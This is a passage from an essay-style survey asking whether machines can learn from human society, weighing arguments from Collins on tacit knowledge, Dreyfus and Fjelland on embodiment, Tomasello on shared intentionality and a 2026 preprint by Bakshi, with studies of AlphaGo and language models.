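Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust the game to get this result. In their pilot experiments, people either found the strategy without help or couldn't learn it. The researchers also excluded the roughly 9% of maps on which avoiding losses would have worked better. The experiment therefore shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but not how often they will. The researchers think people will preserve a discovery only if they rarely make it themselves, can learn it, and can recognise it as an improvement. In their computer simulation, machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random instead of choosing the best performer.

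Go seems to meet these conditions, since human players have improved by studying AlphaGo's moves. Chess grandmasters have also learned to apply ideas extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions but have not yet learned from it how to predict protein shapes themselves.

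Michael Muthukrishna, who developed the idea of the collective brain with Henrich, sees AI as a new source of variation for human culture. *AI isn't coming for your job. It's coming for your mind* (2026), an essay by an investment manager at Baillie Gifford, which owns shares in AI companies, summarises his view. He argues that people have so far learned through genetic evolution, culture and individual experience, and that AI adds another way by searching the record of human culture for patterns that neither a culture nor an individual would find. In Henrich's model of population size, skill grows faster when learners' results vary more, so unusual strategies from machines could speed up progress. Language models tend to give similar answers, which would slow it down.

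The essay also notes that the documented benefits mostly involve elite performers in competitive fields with clear feedback. A Go player finds out within hours whether a strange move was good. A head teacher who adopts a chatbot's plan for teaching reading may wait years and still not know whether the plan or the new intake of pupils caused any change in results.

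## Does learning from people require belonging to a society?

A machine could learn quickly, work well with a teacher and make discoveries without belonging to any community. According to the membership form of the claim, it would still lack know-how that comes only from living among others. This could justify the word "never" only if no machine could ever live among others in the way that gives people this know-how.

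### Greetings, salutes and lasers

The sociologist Harry Collins has developed the most detailed argument of this kind. In outline:

1. Fluent language depends on collective tacit knowledge, which is know-how that lives in a community's practice and that nobody has fully written down.
2. People acquire this knowledge only through socialisation, which means growing into a group by taking part in its life and conversation.
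3. Computers do not go through socialisation.
4. Therefore computers cannot use language fluently.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) illustrate this kind of knowledge by comparing a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute the same way every time, but someone who greets a judge, a grieving friend and a colleague she has already met twice that morning has to greet each one differently. The wrong greeting can come across as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness. No rulebook covers every case, and customs change, so newcomers learn how to greet people by spending time with those who already know.

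Some unwritten knowledge, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, is easier to put on paper. Scientists who tried to build an early type of high-voltage laser from circuit diagrams often failed because they put a heavy component, the capacitor, on the bench. A group with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. Visitors could copy this arrangement without knowing why it mattered. Physicists later explained it in print, where a machine could learn it. Collective tacit knowledge is harder for a machine to get from text because it keeps changing with the community.

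The weakest premise is now the first, at least if "fluent" has its ordinary meaning. Language models write fluently without having grown up in any group. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a particular character. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that the models write fluent English and says that learning from the internet is much closer to socialisation than older methods were. He now argues mainly that they lack judgement about what is true and what is worth reading.

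Collins thinks this is because language models' upbringing starts too late. Children learn to speak and to tell right from wrong at home, learn to write at school, and then specialize. A language model starts most of the way through the school stage and learns only from what is on the internet. Collins speculates that babies first grasp the idea of truth because their families call a rattle a rattle every time, and the internet isn't that consistent. He thinks a newborn who could read, and whose only introduction to the world was the internet, would have the same problem as the model.

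The thought experiment shows that Collins does not think the obstacle is what the learner is made of. He suggests that future models might understand speech and recognise objects well enough to get the equivalent of a family upbringing. His 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, as quoted on the website Conversational Leadership, claims only that no computer will become fully embedded in human society through "incremental progress based on current techniques". This leaves open that a new technique could succeed, and the book predates today's chatbots.

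### How physicists ignore a paper

Collins's best example of judgement comes from the physicists who detect gravitational waves, a community he has studied for 45 years. He sent a small group of them a paper by a physics professor who argued that detectors like theirs, which send laser light through long airless tubes, could not detect the waves. One physicist said the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but the group recognised it as fringe science and chose not to follow it up.

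Their reasons, as Collins and Thorne list them, were mostly about the paper's background. They had never heard of the journal or the author, or seen similar work by him. He had few scientific achievements, and the journal's contributors kept citing each other. The style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like another attack on relativity, long after physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously. Collins added that their training had taught them what to pay attention to.

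Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make these judgements mainly by talking to each other in small, closed groups, which language models can't join. However, they did not test how a model would judge the fringe paper. They concede that a model might reach the same verdict from written sources, but say that physicists wouldn't trust a verdict based on what is common in the literature, because that standard would also rule out every radical new idea. The physicists knew they might be missing "an unknown Einstein", and they had considered some unlikely claims from people who had earned their respect.

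But much of the evidence the physicists used is in writing. A program with web access can look up a journal, an author's record and who cites whom. It might still give this evidence the wrong weight. Researchers could test this by giving physicists and models the same new papers, some mainstream and some fringe, and comparing which ones each group would read.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Two physicists marked GPT-5.1's answers to questions about their fields, including several from fringe theories. One question was about a link between the golden ratio and the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. GPT-5.1 answered that the resemblance was a coincidence, and its answer received 8 and 9 out of 10. Most of its marks were between 7 and 9. So it could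 reject fringe ideas when asked about them directly, probably because mainstream physics dominates what people have written.

Models did worse when they had to notice a problem themselves. Collins and colleagues told several of them that the LIGO detector had found a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write this up for a physics journal. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy black hole, because the frequency of its signal would be too low. This suggests that the models lacked an insider's sense of what is plausible. But the researchers had asked them to write up the finding, not check it, which may have discouraged objections.

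### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne used a variation on a well-known puzzle to try to separate understanding from familiarity. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. She picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and shows her a goat. She should switch to box B, which has a two-in-three chance of containing the car. In April 2025, they gave 20 language models a version of the game set after an apocalypse, and all 20 advised switching.

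Collins and Thorne also asked people, after explaining the original puzzle to them. All ten whose answers were analysed considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol. If so, staying with box A gives her a two-in-three chance of getting it. These answers contrast strikingly with the models', though Collins and Thorne discarded four other replies, including a bare "yes" that amounted to the models' answer.

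They predict that models will soon solve this puzzle because people will have discussed it in writing. In their view, many apparent improvements in models' reasoning really come from changes in the text that people supply. Testing this requires puzzles that nobody has discussed. If newer models did better on those than older models, the supply of written solutions couldn't explain the improvement. One of Collins's own variations already causes some difficulty for this view. He had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT dealt with this "perfectly". He and Thorne say they are still puzzled by how it did so.

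### Would hearing the conversation be enough?

One might think a neural network can't contain tacit knowledge at all, since its training consists of explicit text. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can, using a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. On this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a fact or rule if it meets three conditions:

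- Its inputs and outputs mean something.
- A single internal mechanism is at work in all the answers that depend on the fact.
- The inputs that concern the fact have something in common that activates the mechanism.

Davies thought networks failed the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that the representations only need to be similar, as they are in language models. She cites an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence of a single mechanism. They edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, and its answers to differently worded questions changed too. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have changed only one answer.

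This shows that networks can store knowledge without storing explicit rules, but Budding leaves aside whether it is knowledge in any stronger sense. Collins asks whether a machine can learn a community's unwritten practice from text and keep up as it changes. The editing experiment doesn't address this, because the location of the Eiffel Tower is common knowledge rather than unwritten practice.

Access to speech might help models learn from people. Collins and Thorne expect models to be able to learn from spoken conversation soon, if they can't already, but they consider this dangerous. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, while a model that learned from everything people say would also learn from cranks and conspiracy theorists. A laboratory could avoid this by letting a model attend only the laboratory's own meetings.

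The physicists did much the same with Collins. He is not a physicist, but he has twice passed an Imitation Game. In this game, a judge questions a member of a group and an outsider posing as one, without seeing either, and tries to tell them apart. His success suggests that conversation can replace a lot of practical experience. Collins thinks he and a model in his position would both still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that real members have. But if he could get that far by listening and talking, it is hard to see why a machine could not. To find out, a laboratory could let one copy of a model attend its meetings and ask questions for a year, while another copy only read the group's papers, and then have both play the Imitation Game. The first copy would need to retain what it learned, which most current models can't do without outside notes.

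### A body and a life among people

For the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the trouble with computers went deeper than missing conversations. He argued that they have no body, no childhood and no culture. People recognise a chair as something to sit on because their knees bend and their legs get tired. The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in 2020. Their reasoning is roughly:

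1. To understand everyday situations as people do, one needs a body, an upbringing and a place in a culture.
2. Computers have none of these.
3. Therefore computers cannot understand everyday situations as people do.

Fjelland says that human-like general intelligence is impossible for computers in principle. But he also writes that they will never achieve it as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world, and a machine might one day meet those conditions. Dreyfus's record also gives reason for caution about such claims. According to Collins, Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins defends him by saying that he relied on what people then knew about how computers play, so his claim about computers in general depended partly on the methods of the day.

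Collins himself doubts that understanding takes much of a body. In the 1990s he cited a case described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine, a woman in her sixties, had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never really used her hands. She had learned about the world largely from people who read to her, and she talked about it intelligently. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front, a back and feelings, and that people had moved her around in the world. If that is enough, a robot could meet most of Dreyfus's requirements, except perhaps having feelings.

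Robots already have bodies, so the second premise does not fully apply to them. In the July 2026 preprint *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that today's robots acquire their abilities in the wrong order. They get concepts such as "gently" from text and pictures on the web and only then learn to control an arm, whereas a child handles cups and spoons before she can talk about them. This is a fair description of robots like Lumo-2, but nobody has shown that the order makes a lasting difference, and engineers could build a robot that learned by touch first. Bakshi also says the evidence doesn't support the claim that general intelligence is impossible without a body.

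A warehouse robot whose weights never change gains nothing from years of working with people, so its experience is not equivalent to growing up among them. If Dreyfus and Fjelland are right, a robot that spent years in a household, remembered what happened there and adjusted to the family's habits should be better at judging everyday situations. If it still misjudged them, their supporters would have to explain what else was missing.

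### Goals that people share

According to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, what is missing might be shared intentionality, which means having joint goals that each person knows to be joint. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs together have such a goal. In 2006, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult play cooperative games with toddlers and with three young chimpanzees raised by people, then suddenly stop. The toddlers often tried to get the adult to continue, but the chimpanzees never did.

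Bakshi uses Tomasello's idea to connect cooperation with culture:

1. Knowledge accumulates over generations only if learners copy accurately.
2. Accurate copying depends on shared intentionality.
3. Machines do not have shared intentionality.
4. Therefore machines cannot take part in building up knowledge.

The second premise doesn't hold for all learners, though it may be true of humans, who can't look inside each other's heads and have to work out what a teacher means. Developers can copy a network's weights exactly, with no shared goal between the original and the copy. In the simulation by Keßler and colleagues, learners acquired much of an expert's map just by following the expert around. Shared intentionality therefore seems to be particular to how humans copy.

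Belonging to a society is more plausible as a general requirement when the skill being learned is cooperative. A person can't carry one end of a sofa well while ignoring what her partner is trying to do. Still, engineers can program at least some cooperative behaviour. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed around 1990 that a team member who discovers that a joint goal is achieved or impossible has to tell the others before giving up on it. Milind Tambe later built such rules into simulated military helicopters. Before he added them, one scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report.

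Tambe's helicopters presumably had no feeling of doing something together. If shared intentionality requires that feeling, they lacked it, but they could still coordinate. Today's models read social cues worse than people do, which makes real teamwork harder for them, but this is a practical problem.

### Having something to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland once wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". People who break a promise may lose a friend, a job or their freedom. A language model loses nothing. One could argue from this as follows:

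1. People learn the norms of their society because they care what happens if they break them.
2. Machines do not care about anything.
3. Therefore machines cannot learn the norms of a society.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be other ways to learn a norm. A spy can master the manners of a country she despises because she wants to avoid getting caught, so a learner's motives can differ from a loyal member's. Machine training replaces the motive with a score, and a model that gets low scores for rude answers will give fewer of them whether or not it minds being rude.

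Collins compares ChatGPT to a psychopath because it makes things up without remorse. The evidence on whether psychopaths know moral norms is mixed. In 1995, James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting people, from conventions, such as not talking in class. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a test that made it harder for offenders to impress the researchers by calling everything wrong, and found that overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well offenders drew the distinction. If the later result is right, someone can know a norm fairly well and care little about it.

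Caring has more to do with whether a norm binds someone than with whether they can learn it. Bakshi points out that contract law presupposes parties who can commit themselves and be held to account. If a company's chatbot promises a refund, the customer can't punish the chatbot, so she has to pursue the company. That is a good reason not to treat the chatbot as a party to the contract, but it may still be able to learn what a promise is and when people expect one.

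Scientific communities also need members who can answer for what they claim. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in 2026 that solutions found with AI often come from people who can't answer questions about them or give talks, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, call such results "rootless" because no human has the practical understanding needed to teach or extend them. But a model that could explain its proof and take questions would provide much of what is missing, even if it cared about nothing and had no reputation to protect.

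### Using a culture and taking part in it

Bakshi proposes 23 conditions for general intelligence, one of which is cultural transmission. A model trained on court judgments has access to the products of a legal culture, but it has not decided a dispute or written an opinion that later judges cited, distinguished or overruled. Bakshi argues that general intelligence may require taking part in a culture by inheriting, reinterpreting and extending its knowledge, and that no system in use did so as of early 2026.

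The argument is weakest where it moves from "human intelligence developed this way" to "any general intelligence must". Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only example and that the need to take part is "harder to establish" than the need to have the products. The preprint defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire and use skills in any field, given enough time and information. To show that general intelligence in this sense requires participation, someone would have to find a field that an outsider can't master even with unlimited access to what the participants have produced and said.

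One of the preprint's testable predictions is that models' scores on cultural transmission and on dealing with institutions will correlate more strongly with each other than either does with their scores on causal reasoning. Such a result would be evidence that the conditions are distinct, but it wouldn't show that a machine needs to meet all of them.

Machines may also be starting to take part in this process. Go players study moves that AlphaGo introduced and teach them to others, so a machine's contribution is now part of a human tradition. AlphaGo didn't argue about the moves or learn from how people responded to them. A judge does both over a career, and a future system with a lasting memory might too.

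### Which arguments could support "never"?

Several of these arguments concern present systems. Language models mostly don't attend laboratory meetings, they gave the standard answer to the apocalypse puzzle in 2025, and they are poor at reading social cues. The February 2026 article in The Conversation also concerns present systems, since it relied on a lack of evidence so far. New evidence could overturn any of these points within a few years.

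Other arguments apply to a program that learns from text, has no body and stops learning when training ends. Dreyfus, Fjelland, Collins and Bakshi all give reasons to think such a program would miss something, and making it larger might not help. But their objections are to how the program learns and lives, so they apply less to a robot that grows up among people and keeps learning from them.

Arguments that apply to all machines most often appeal to feeling, as Daniel Andler's does. But nobody has shown that learning what people know requires feeling, and we have no accepted theory of consciousness for determining whether a machine can feel.

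Chuma and colleagues offer a different reason. They argue that knowledge passed only among machines reaches "at most an animal grade". In the branch of philosophy they draw on, animal knowledge is roughly a reliably true belief held without insight into why it is reliable. They call this part of their argument a conjecture, and two of the four work for a company that sells the memory hardware their paper discusses. Their claim is also about machines that learn from each other, so it doesn't rule out a machine that learns from people.

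If a society is defined as a group of humans, no machine can belong to one, but that definition doesn't limit what a machine can learn. Similarly, a foreigner who is refused citizenship after living in a country for 40 years may know its customs better than many citizens do.
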